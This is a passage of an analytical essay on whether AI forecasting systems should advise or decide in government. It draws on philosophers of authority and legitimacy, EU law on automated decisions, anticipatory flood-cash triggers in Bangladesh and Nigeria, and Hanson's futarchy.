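The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Member state governments then discussed a compromise in the Council, dated 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). EDRi, a digital-rights group that opposed the Commission's changes, reported that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the draft compromise (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). By June the Council seemed likely to deliver less reform than the Commission wanted, and the file was moving to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Until Parliament and the governments agree on a change, the existing Article 22 applies, as the court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

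Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also says that they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. It does not expressly require evidence that they catch errors, which Green wants agencies to produce.

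The high-risk list includes certain uses in policing, migration, courts and public benefits, so it could cover software like the visa office's. It does not include forecasts of coups, wars or interest rates as such. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could well argue that its coup forecasts are exempt on those grounds.

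## Whether better predictions give a right to decide

European law restricts some automated decisions about individuals, but it doesn't settle whether a system that predicts better than ministers should replace them. Suppose that in ten years the foreign minister's software is plainly better than her whole department at forecasting what each policy would lead to. It might then seem perverse to let her go on deciding. The argument for handing over the decision runs as follows:

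1. Whoever makes political decisions best should make them.
2. An AI forecasting system predicts the consequences of policies best.
3. Therefore the system should make the decisions.

The argument that better predictions give a right to decide depends on the premise that whoever predicts consequences best also decides best, which is often false. Suppose a town has a 7% chance of a flood. The software estimates this probability exactly, but its supplier counted only damage to buildings and set the threshold for evacuation at 10%, so the software keeps everybody at home. The mayor's threshold is 5%, which reflects what the townspeople think their lives are worth. Her estimates can be off by two percentage points, but any estimate from 5% to 9% leads her to evacuate. She therefore makes the better decision by the town's own values, even though her forecasts are less accurate.

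Supporters of the argument could reply that someone should simply give the software the right values. Suppose, then, that a system takes the public's goals as given and reliably picks the policy that best achieves them. Would it have a right to decide?

### The case for rule by the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends what he calls the competence principle in *Against Democracy* (2016). It holds that it is presumptively unjust for governments to take away people's liberty or property, or badly damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan concludes that we should presumptively replace an incompetent method of making political decisions with a competent one.

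Juries show the appeal of the idea. If jurors sleep through the evidence and then convict a man, he has a complaint even if he is guilty. People who have to pay a tax or fight in a war seem to have the same complaint against ministers who never tried to find out what the tax or war would achieve.

But the principle requires only that decision-makers be competent, while the argument from competence needs them to be the most competent available. If 80% of a minister's decisions turn out well and 85% of the software's would, she may still be competent, and the principle then gives no reason to remove her, though it would if she were guessing. Brennan himself proposes epistocracy, which gives more power to people with more political knowledge. He would need a further argument to give power to a machine.

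In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) argues that a society's fundamental moral values set the standard for its policies, and that governments should adopt the policies that best meet this standard. He adds that AI may become better than people at finding such policies in certain areas, such as engineering and complex economic problems. To test the argument, he imagines that a society discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People put in goals and constraints, and the box returns policies. In rigorous tests it far outperforms human experts. Nobody has found a major error in its answers, but people can't work out how it reaches them.

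Sætra thinks the society could reasonably use such a box, provided people keep control of its goals, supervise its performance and can take over if it fails. He did not believe the AI of 2020 could fill this role. He also calls his defence shallow because it leaves out problems such as bias and the loss of freedom. In a later episode of the podcast Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that every society mixes technocracy with democracy but that we should be wary of "trying to go all out".

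His proposal avoids a common complaint about government by machine, because the public chooses the ends and leaves only the means to the box. But ends and means are hard to keep apart. Sætra suggests that AI could control traffic lights and speed limits to keep traffic moving and minimise casualties. These goals conflict, because a higher speed limit saves time but causes more deaths. The public would have to decide how many hours of saved driving time are worth one life, whether a child's life counts for more, and how much noise the neighbours should put up with. Setting all these weights is much of what legislatures do now, and the system's designers will set any that the public doesn't.

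Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political. He points to the WeBuildAI project, where members of the public helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. This is encouraging, but a food service has only a few goals, and the people involved can discuss them all. A foreign ministry can't list in advance everything its country might have to give up to prevent a coup.

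### Whether a forecaster could have authority on Raz's view

Even if an AI system always picked the best policy, it wouldn't be obvious that anyone had a duty to obey it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the most promising way to derive authority from competence, because he sees authority as a service to the people subject to it. He calls this theory the service conception, and he restates and modifies it in *The Problem of Authority*.

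The central idea, the normal justification thesis, is that the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating A's directives as binding than by relying on his own judgement. The directives then replace B's own weighing of those reasons, because if he reweighed them each time and obeyed only when he agreed, he would lose the benefit of A's better judgement.

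Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger how. The second passenger already has a duty to try to save a life, and can best fulfil it by doing what the doctor says because the doctor says it. The doctor doesn't need to know more about ethics than anyone else.

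An AI forecasting system could have this kind of authority. Suppose a town council has voted to evacuate whenever the chance of a flood reaches 5%. The software estimates a 6% chance and predicts that the south road will be under water within an hour. Residents who have to leave will probably do better by following its directions than by guessing. Similarly, Viehoff allows that a government's chief scientist may have authority over how citizens fulfil a democratically imposed duty to limit infections.

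Viehoff doesn't regard this as a core case of political authority, though, because the scientist's orders bind people only if they already have the duty. Governments don't attach that condition when they order parents to send their children to school, and they punish those who refuse. To justify such an order, a government has to weigh the child's prospects against the parents' freedom and everything else at stake. A ruler who claimed authority from expertise would therefore need better moral judgement than the citizens, as well as better predictions.

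People also have to be able to tell who the expert is. Suppose a resident makes the right choice 65% of the time on his own and could instead follow one of five rival systems. One system is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 50% of the time. If he picks one at random, he will be right 58% of the time, so he would do better to ignore them all. Following a system helps him only if his chance of picking the good one is above 37.5%.

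Forecasters meet this condition unusually well. Viehoff points out that people who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Similarly, people who know nothing about rivers can check whether the town flooded, and Brier scores can help people who disagree about almost everything else agree on which system predicts best. Moral judgement has no equivalent test, because citizens can only use their own moral views to check whether somebody has balanced liberty and safety correctly. People with different views will therefore pick different experts. Since political authority has to cover nearly everyone in a territory, Viehoff concludes that expertise is very unlikely to justify it in a society with diverse moral views.

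A law could avoid the disagreement by requiring everyone to obey whichever system carried an official seal. Children obey their parents in roughly this way, and benefit from it without understanding that their parents know better. Viehoff thinks such policies are very probably not worth adopting for political authority. One danger is that people who looked only at the seal wouldn't notice if the system's forecasts got worse.

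A forecaster could therefore meet Raz's test for some choices about how to reach a goal that other people had already set. The evidence would have to come from similar choices, and for many political decisions it would have to include causal forecasts, which people can rarely check. The test would be much easier to pass for flood warnings than for foreign policy.

Some philosophers reject the test itself. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the prospect of complying better with one's reasons is the wrong kind of reason for someone else to have authority. For example, a neighbour might manage your savings better than you do. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to order you to save, and you don't wrong her if you refuse. Raz partly answers this by adding the condition that complying with reasons must matter more than deciding for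 oneself, so people may be entitled to manage their own savings badly. This does little to support a forecaster's claim to authority, since many democrats think it matters that citizens decide their common affairs for themselves, even if they sometimes decide badly.

### Estlund's question: what makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund gives the best-known objection to rule by experts. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he argues that it doesn't follow that these people should rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient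 needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority has to come from somewhere else.

Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, but it doesn't have to satisfy everyone. Someone who believes that his race should rule the others will reject political equality, but his view isn't qualified, so his objection doesn't count. A view can still qualify if it is mistaken. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, Estlund says, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a reasonable person can doubt that economists or university graduates know best, so their knowledge doesn't entitle them to rule her, even if she is wrong.

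An AI forecasting system has an advantage over the economists. If it had forecast thousands of floods in public and beaten every rival, a citizen who denied its skill at this would look unreasonable. But she could reasonably doubt that a record of three-month forecasts shows much about a ten-year alliance, or that the system's measure of success is the right one. A public record can therefore make a narrow claim to expertise generally acceptable, but people could still reasonably dispute that the system is fit to govern.

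Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that if it is arrogant to rule others because you know better, it is more arrogant to rule them when you don't. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* (2006) that his question was not rhetorical. He thinks bosses can be legitimate, but not merely because they know best. Caplan responded in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that this was close to circular.

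Caplan has a point, because much depends on who decides which views are qualified. Thomas Mulligan, who is more sympathetic to epistocracy, argues that Estlund's objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government, since reasonable people object to majority rule as well. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's argument does not rule out some forms of epistocracy, but he offers a more modest reason why expertise need not bring authority, which is that the options available may depend on who is choosing. Unions might accept a pay freeze that they had negotiated with an elected government but strike against the same freeze if a machine imposed it. The machine would then have worse options, so even if it chose the best of them, an elected government that chose less well could still get a better result.

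This is a useful point against the argument from competence because it doesn't depend on any theory of qualified views. It is an empirical claim, though, so it could be false in some fields. For example, people might prefer a machine to set interest rates if they thought politicians would cut rates before every election.

Estlund's defence of democracy rests on more than fairness. Tossing a coin between two policies is fair, but nobody thinks it would have the same authority as an election. He compares democracy with a jury. Verdicts bind people even when they are mistaken, partly because trials tend to get the answer right and partly because people with very different outlooks can accept the procedure. A jailer may not release a convicted man because he thinks the verdict was wrong, and a mob may not punish someone whom the jury acquitted. A detective who was right more often than juries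 would not gain the right to release prisoners. On this view, a forecasting system that was right more often than parliament would not gain parliament's powers either.

### Whether citizens would still be equals

A system that decided for everyone would also take away each citizen's share in political power. Sætra replies that it might make citizens more equal than any democracy has, because they would all be free to debate society's moral direction and equally excluded from making policy. He adds that few people take part in policymaking today, and that officials and experts already make many decisions for the rest.

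But equality of this kind is easy to achieve. Estlund points out that when a coin toss decides, everyone has an equal chance of changing the outcome because nobody has any chance. In practice, citizens would also have less power than the engineers who built the system and the council that Sætra proposes to oversee it. A minister has more power than other citizens too, but they can vote her government out. Sætra could give the public similar control over the council, and his scheme would need something like this to answer the objection.

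The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that institutions must treat citizens as equals and that citizens must be able to see that they do. People disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to misjudge the interests of those who live differently. If citizens had to take equal treatment on trust, they would have little protection against other people's errors. It is therefore a problem if nobody can understand how a system reaches its decisions.

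### Opacity and publicly accessible reasons

The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "algocracy" for rule by algorithms, and objects to it largely because it is opaque. If a system is useful because it reasons in ways that people can't, they may also be unable to check its reasoning.

Sætra replies that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand, and that they judge the advice by its results. Danaher's answer, a good one, is that an existing problem doesn't excuse a more serious version of it. Sætra responds that he is only comparing AI with the governments we have, and that more efficiency without losses elsewhere would be an improvement.

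Judging a system by its results is sensible when it controls traffic lights, because a city can count journeys and accidents within weeks, but it works much less well when the system forecasts coups. Sætra's magical decision box is easy to trust because Sætra stipulates that it has passed rigorous tests. No foreign ministry could test a real system on enough alliances to know that it could safely stop asking for reasons.

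*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only indirectly, when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Suppose a government orders a family to leave their home to make room for a flood barrier, and says only that the software recommended it. The family can't find out whether the software used the wrong map, so they can't appeal effectively. On this view, the government wrongs them by denying them a proper hearing, and it might be able to use an opaque system legitimately as long as it gave them an explanation they could test and a fair chance to challenge it.

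On one influential view, officials who apply the law owe people an adequate explanation, which must connect the decision to the law and to the facts of the particular case and be accessible to the people affected. The police can fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns a sports car and sports car owners often speed. A machine-learning system that scores people by their resemblance to earlier offenders relies on reasoning uncomfortably close to the second kind, and a defendant may not even learn which resemblances affected the score.

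This objection is strong against automated decisions about individuals but weaker against using forecasts in general policy, where statistical reasons are normal. A government can ban a pesticide because it raises cancer rates, without showing that it harmed any particular person. A minister who acted on a coup forecast could publish the probability, the action threshold and her reasons for choosing that threshold, or at least give them to a parliamentary committee. The system's 30% estimate would be only part of her justification. Its written explanation wouldn't supply the rest, since a language model can give a fluent rationale that doesn't describe how it arrived at the number.

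Demanding an explanation of every step would also be too strict, since nobody expects a police officer to explain how she recognised a face. A more workable standard would require the decision to adopt the system to be public and reasoned, and would let people appeal to a body that doesn't rely on automated decisions. An appeal to similar software would be a poor check on the original decision.

The standard should probably be higher for more important decisions. The political scientist Eva Erman, interviewed in IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, finds it very difficult to see how AI could make laws legitimately in a democracy. She describes a sliding scale from legislation through policymaking to administrative decisions, where authorities already use AI. She says that humans are extremely biased and that AI might reduce favouritism. So a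 case for automating some permits or benefit payments may be sound without supporting letting AI make laws.

### Prediction as a form of power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy: Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), questions whether the system is a neutral forecaster, as the objections so far have assumed. Harford quotes her as saying that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there". He adds that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that may soon be making those predictions.

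Véliz's remark is too strong if taken literally, since astronomers predict eclipses with near certainty but have no power over the moon. It applies better to forecasts about people, which can be self-fulfilling. If a government stopped building roads in a region because its system predicted decline, people there would have good grounds to object that the forecast had helped to determine their future, even if it proved accurate.

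Handing decisions to a system also gives power to its developers. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that nobody has given these outsiders the standing to make policy. For example, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gained influence over whether American defendants stayed in jail before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt think we should ask what entitles those who control such a system to this power before we ask whether its decisions are fair or accurate, because making the system fairer could help entrench power that its owners should never have had. They accept that in many cases an organisation already has legitimate power to decide and needs no new permission, but argue that a new supplier or a real change in how the organisation decides creates a new relationship that must be justified.

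Sætra notes that putting AI in power in a sense puts its makers in power, and that most of them want to make profits. He would not object to rule by a system that nobody had made, but real systems have makers and so need robust supervision.

Competition between suppliers could weaken the threat. Good forecasting systems are now cheap enough for an individual to build, so a ministry could compare several, and journalists and opposition parties could run their own. This would make it harder for a company to slant a forecast unnoticed. Competition would help less if all the systems relied on the same few language models or if one supplier had exclusive access to government files, and it would not address the problem of a government that wants a forecast to come true.

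### A duty to consult and a duty to obey

Even if none of this gives the system a right to rule, it may be wrong for officials to ignore it. They hold power on behalf of other people, so they ought to decide as well as they reasonably can, which takes good methods as well as good intentions.

The statisticians Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling describe an expensive mistake in American education. Research on 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small. The Gates Foundation spent $1.7 billion on creating small schools, and several other agencies and a government department followed its lead. But the worst schools also tended to be small, because a few unusually strong or weak pupils affect the average more in a small school. The people involved meant well and had data, but overlooked this fairly simple statistical point.

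Consulting a good forecast can be very valuable even if it doesn't settle the decision. Suppose 2% of storms flood the town with the 5% threshold, where an evacuation costs 10 million and prevents a loss of 200 million if it floods. A mayor who knows only that rate never evacuates, because 2% is below the threshold, and loses an average of 4 million per storm. Suppose a system can pick out the one storm in ten that has a 20% chance of flooding, and correctly rules out a flood in the other nine. If she evacuates only for that one storm, the average cost falls to 1 million. The forecast then saves her 3 million per storm and costs a few dollars to consult.

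This is a good argument for a duty to consult the forecast, but not for a duty to obey it. A duty to consult means that she should get the forecast, consider it seriously and have a reason if she departs from it. The system may lack information she has, for example that engineers have just opened a dam upstream. A duty to consult lets her act on that information, which she would have to set aside if she had to treat the system's output as binding in Raz's sense.

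Officials would have a duty to consult a system only if there is evidence that it is accurate on similar questions and consulting it takes no more time than the decision allows. If a system is unfair to some group of citizens, for example because it uses data that underrates their needs, officials have no duty to consult it until someone has fixed it. They may still experiment carefully with imperfect systems while the evidence is coming in. A minister should choose the system before she sees its forecast, because the duty would have little value if she could ask five suppliers and cite only the forecast she liked.

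Proving that a system improves decisions is harder than proving that it predicts well, but people who want to give an AI system power in government should have to provide that proof. They might reply that if nobody can tell whether the system chose the best option, nobody can tell that it did any harm either. However, the system could still do harm that nobody detects.

Estlund's theory also supports a duty to consult experts, although it rules out a duty to obey them merely because they are experts. In his view, elections and parliaments have authority partly because they tend to make better decisions than chance would. A parliament that refused to consider easily obtained, reliable forecasts would therefore weaken its claim to be obeyed.

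Better forecasting can also be a reason to give someone an office. Viehoff distinguishes this from the claim that people must obey an expert because of her expertise. A government might appoint the best economist in the country to run its central bank, but her power to set interest rates comes from the law that created the post. If it appoints a mediocre economist instead, he gets that power. Similarly, if a legislature can authorise an AI system to carry out a task, the system's accuracy could be a good reason to do so, but a more accurate rival would have no right to take the task over.

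### Why public acceptance is not legitimacy

Perhaps public approval would be enough to give an AI system the right to decide. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested attitudes to AI decision-making in a 2020 experiment about the European Union. Participants tended to see an AI system as illegitimate if it decided alone, but they rated the process and results of joint decisions by politicians and AI about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed.

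People's answers are evidence of what they believe, not of whether they are right. Stone and Mittelstadt call public belief in a power's legitimacy "descriptive legitimacy", which they trace to the sociologist Max Weber. A power has normative legitimacy if it is in fact morally permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel distinction for authority. A state has *de facto* authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule, even if it has no such right.

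Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect public approval of automated systems to be a poor guide to their legitimacy. People stop questioning an institution once it is part of daily life, and they may take a calculation to be objective because a computer did it. Companies often keep their methods secret, so the public may approve of a system without knowing what it does. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until people learned how they had behaved. An institution can also be legitimate without public approval, such as a court that protects an unpopular minority even if most voters wish it would stop.

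Public acceptance still matters in practice. An evacuation order is useless if residents ignore it, and public anger can force a government or a company to change a system that should be changed. Stone and Mittelstadt compare this pressure with the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. Polls can also reveal objections that the designers missed.

An election differs from a poll because voters are using a power to choose who governs them. AI candidates are no longer purely hypothetical. *Synthetic political actors* (2026) examines candidates and parties built around AI, whose supporters promise efficiency and neutrality. Such a candidate would gain no right to govern from a poll in which 60% of people said they would trust it. It would have a much better claim if 51% voted for it under a law that let it stand, limited its powers and allowed voters to remove it, even if its forecasts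 were no more accurate than its opponent's.

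## Rules under which a forecast triggers action

An AI candidate would need voters to give it a whole office. A trigger gives a forecast much less power. People decide in advance what they will do and how bad the forecast has to be, and the forecast only determines when they do it. Aid agencies already handle some floods this way, which they call anticipatory action. Their best-studied programme is the one that the UN ran in Bangladesh in 2020:

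| Part of the trigger | Bangladesh, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Event | A flood on the Jamuna river of a size expected about once in five years |
| Forecast source | An international flood model for the first stage, the government's own model for the second |
| Action threshold | First stage: a chance above 50% that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. Second stage: a forecast water level 0.85 metres above the official danger level |
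| Agreed action | 4,500 taka (about $53) for each listed household, plus animal feed, storage drums and hygiene kits |
| Money set aside | $5.34 million |
| Power to stop | No cash before the second stage, and almost no scope for changes after the first |

### The 2020 floods in Bangladesh

Floods cover about a quarter of Bangladesh in an average year and can cover more than 60% in a bad one. In 2019, cash from the UN's emergency fund reached households about 100 days after the water peaked. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency aid, wanted to pay people before the peak, and its *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) sets out the plan.

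The Centre for Humanitarian Data tested both flood models on past years, and teams from OCHA, the Red Cross and the Bangladesh Red Crescent then revised the thresholds so that the two stages would more often fire in the same floods. In the historical record, both stages still fired together in only about 40% of cases, with the first firing alone in 30% and the second alone in the rest. A first-stage warning would therefore have led to a payment about four times in seven. That is tolerable because acting on the weaker first warning costs little. Staff telephone the people on the list and check their accounts, and the cash is paid only after the five-day forecast triggers the second stage.

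The heads of the UN agencies in Bangladesh endorsed the plan on 25 June 2020, and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it the next day. On 4 July the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which combines weather forecasts with a model of the river, forecast a more than 50% chance of a severe flood between 14 and 16 July, according to CERF, the emergency fund that supplied the money. That started the first stage. On 11 July the government's model predicted that the river would pass 20.35 metres at the Bahadurabad gauge, and this released the cash. The World Food Programme (WFP) sent the first payments by mobile phone on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the gauge. More than half of the households got their money that day, others on 15, 16 and 18 July, and the last group on 30 July, nearly two weeks after the predicted peak.

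Nobody had to decide that week whether the flood was serious enough to act on. The agencies also had little opportunity to reconsider, since OCHA had told them they would have no time to change their projects after the first warning. The senior UN official in the country could call a meeting, but its purpose was to coordinate the work. In practice, the second forecast was the main safeguard against a false alarm.

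The trigger worked better than the payment list. OCHA had planned for WFP to pay 55,500 households, but WFP paid only 23,434. Covid restrictions prevented the agencies from registering people in person, so WFP relied on old lists. It also had time to hire only one mobile-money company, bKash, and people without a working bKash account got nothing.

Choosing the threshold was partly a judgement about how much hardship justifies paying early. On the same river, the Bangladesh Red Crescent's *Forecast based early action triggered in Bangladesh for Floods EAP2019BD02* (2020) describes a smaller scheme that acts only on a forecast of a flood of a size expected once in ten years. The scheme's first stage was triggered on 24 June, before the UN had approved its own plan.

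Money set aside for a forecast may also go unused. The UN guaranteed funding for one automatic payout over two years. If a one-in-five-year flood is equally likely every year, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so the money was more likely to sit unused than to be paid out. Donors have to accept this or let unspent money carry over to later years. The scheme has continued after its pilot. ReliefWeb reports that the UN's Bangladesh trigger fired again in July 2024, four days before the flood.

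### Whether the early cash helped

WFP's reliance on bKash gave researchers a comparison group. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,803 households that WFP had picked to receive the cash with 2,235 on the same lists that missed out, mostly because their account was inactive or they used another company. It compares households within the same villages and adjusts for education, family size and housing. The researchers telephoned people 10 to 12 weeks after the payments, and after five months they asked a smaller group about hunger during the flood.

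| Outcome | Without the transfer | With the transfer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Household took some action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Household moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

These are good results for $53, which buys about two weeks' food, but some of them faded. After five months, children in households that had not received the cash were eating as often as children in those that had, although adults who had received it still ate better.

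The study was not a randomised experiment, and people who keep a working mobile account may also be better at coping with floods. The two groups looked similar apart from a small difference in schooling, but nobody had surveyed them before the flood. The hunger figures rely on people's memory and are less certain than the table suggests. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), estimated a 36% reduction in days without food, compared with 62% in the final version.

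The more serious limit for trigger design is that the study compares cash with no cash. As Pople and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how much better it is to pay on a forecast than to pay the same amount quickly once the water has risen. It also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the warning that came with it. Only 60% of the households without the transfer remembered getting any early warning, so people may have learned from the sudden payment that a flood was coming. If that information produced most of the benefit, a text message would have achieved much of the effect at almost no cost.

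### AI flood forecasts in Nigeria

Google's Flood Hub uses machine learning to forecast river floods in more than 80 countries, including many places with few gauges. The charity GiveDirectly used it in Kogi State, Nigeria, in 2024, and describes the results in *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). The trigger fired when the forecast showed 20% of a community's land under water. Between 29 August and 6 October, the charity sent $105 each to 3,250 people, before the flood peaked on 21 October.

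All 53 communities flooded, so by GiveDirectly's account there were no false alarms at the community level. But the charity had picked them because they were so prone to flooding, and paying everyone there each September without a forecast might have worked as well. GiveDirectly also had residents watch the water, and they caught some early floods that the AI alone might have missed.

In two wards of the pilot, GiveDirectly paused the triggered payments to check people's identities, so about 1,400 people weren't paid until 24 October, three days after the peak. The check may have prevented fraud, but these people lost the benefit of being paid early.

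A larger programme followed in Adamawa State in 2025. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) describes a trigger that drew on both GloFAS and Flood Hub. It fired on 8 September, releasing $7 million, and WFP paid cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours. The flood came as predicted, according to ReliefWeb's *After Activation Review*. But WFP attributes the decision to a GloFAS forecast, so the success is poor evidence for Flood Hub's AI model.

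The scheme operated in only four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region. WFP had no contingency money or food stocks in case things got worse. A river trigger also doesn't cover flash floods, which the International Rescue Committee (IRC) calls extremely difficult to predict with current systems.

Hydrologists disagree about how good Google's model is. Scroll.in reports that Google's researchers consider it comparable to GloFAS. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) put its rates of false positives and false negatives above 90% and object that Google's claims rest on subjective choices the company never examined. If nine warnings in ten were false, a charity paying $105 per person on each warning would spend $1,050 for every recipient who was then flooded, and if nine floods in ten came without a warning, most flood victims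 would receive no payment.

Those rates seem to conflict with the evidence from Kogi, but both could be right. Error rates depend on how large a flood must be, and how close to the predicted date, to count as a hit. A model can fail on rare extremes around the world and still be useful on one river that floods nearly every year. Incomplete flood records can also inflate error rates. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* reports an audit of a different model, in which many apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods that the news had missed. An agency should therefore test the model on its own river, against gauges or satellite images, before using its forecasts to release money.

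The agency also has to choose how much of a village must be at risk before it acts. GiveDirectly used 20% in Kogi but planned to wait for more than half in Bangladesh, where it would also check the forecast against river gauges. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more floods, whichever model supplies the forecast.

### Rules against discretion

Even a wise and well-meaning government may do better by committing to a rule in advance, although a good official could in theory do everything that a trigger does and also respond to facts that the trigger leaves out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using floods as one of their examples.

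Suppose that families would gain 10 million by building on a flood plain instead of on higher ground. Once the houses are there, a levee costing 30 million would prevent damage of 100 million, so the government builds it. The families expect this, so they build on the flood plain, and the country ends up 20 million worse off. If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, the families would stay on higher ground and the country would avoid this loss. Deciding case by case therefore gives a worse result than the rule, even though each decision is sensible when the government makes it. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to make such rules hard to change, for instance by delaying any new rule for two years.

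Kydland and Prescott's argument is about promises that a government will later want to break. Flood relief has a simpler problem. Agreeing who pays and who receives takes longer than the five or ten days of warning that a forecast gives. A trigger helps because people finish the negotiation before the flood season starts. Kydland and Prescott's argument counts slightly against anticipatory cash, since a guaranteed payment rewards living on the flood plain, though a payment of $53 is unlikely to persuade anyone to move there.

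Milton Friedman suggested that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve in running monetary policy. It would increase the quantity of money by the same percentage every year, without forecasting anything. Friedman thought that monetary policy took effect after long and variable delays and that economists' forecasts were too poor to time it well, so the safest rule was one that didn't depend on them. Better forecasts therefore weaken his case for a fixed rule and make a rule that responds to forecasts more attractive.

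Friedman's proposal also shows how rules can go wrong. It assumed a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money and how much people spend. That relationship broke down in America in the 1980s, partly because banks had begun to offer new kinds of account. A computer programmed with his original rule would have kept following it, but central banks gave up their money targets. Friedman himself told the Financial Times in 2003 that such targets had not been a success.

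A rule needs an exception clause because no list of conditions can cover every case. If officials can suspend the rule whenever "circumstances require", they regain their discretion, and everyone will expect them to use it. A narrower clause would name the grounds for suspension, such as a broken gauge or evidence of tampering with the payment system, and require whoever uses it to publish the reasons. An expiry date also helps. The Bangladesh pilot ran for two years and guaranteed one payout, so a badly chosen threshold could not have emptied the fund.

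The UN also left its ordinary procedures in place. If the trigger missed a flood, officials could still ask the emergency fund for money, though aid would be as slow as before. The rule guaranteed a minimum response without preventing a larger one. That makes a trigger much easier to accept than Friedman's computer, which would have replaced the officials altogether.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson would extend this kind of rule to nearly everything a government does. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes his system, futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and a proposal would become law when betting markets clearly indicated that it would raise that measure.

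Take a proposal to cut tariffs, and a welfare measure that runs from 0 to 100 and that officials will calculate in ten years. Traders can buy two assets:

- The first pays $1 for each point of welfare if the tariff cut becomes law. If it doesn't, buyers get their money back.
- The second pays $1 for each point if tariffs stay as they are. If the cut becomes law, buyers get their money back.

If the first asset trades at $62 and the second at $60, the prices imply that the cut would add two points, so the cut becomes law. Anyone who thinks $62 is too high can sell the first asset, and will make money in ten years if they are right.

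In Bangladesh people chose the action and the forecast only triggered it, whereas in futarchy anybody can propose an action and the forecasts determine which proposals are adopted. An informed outsider can therefore defeat a bad policy without winning an election or an argument. But the results depend heavily on the welfare measure. If it leaves out prisoners' welfare, a policy that makes prisons cheaper and crueller will pass, and voters can correct this only by noticing the omission and changing the measure.

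Hanson's scheme also has difficulty with small decisions. A new bypass might raise national welfare by a thousandth of a point, which no trader could detect in a price that moves by half a point a week. The scheme therefore suits large reforms better than routine decisions, unless it uses narrower measures for the smaller ones. The refunds also make the prices conditional forecasts rather than causal ones. Hanson can reply that the gap between the two should be smaller when the price determines the decision, because officials with private information no longer choose which proposals pass.

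Critics worry most about manipulation. An importers' lobby could buy the first asset until it reached $65. Hanson replies that better-informed traders could then profit by selling, which would push the price back down. That is persuasive for a busy market, but less so for an obscure proposal with a dozen traders, who would have to tie up their money for ten years to collect.

An AI system could replace the traders. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that one of the main aims of research on AI forecasters is to match the accuracy of prediction markets and extend it to many more questions. A government could then get an estimate for every bypass without finding anyone to bet on it. It could also ask the system directly what would happen if it imposed a policy, though AI systems have not yet been shown to answer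 such questions well.

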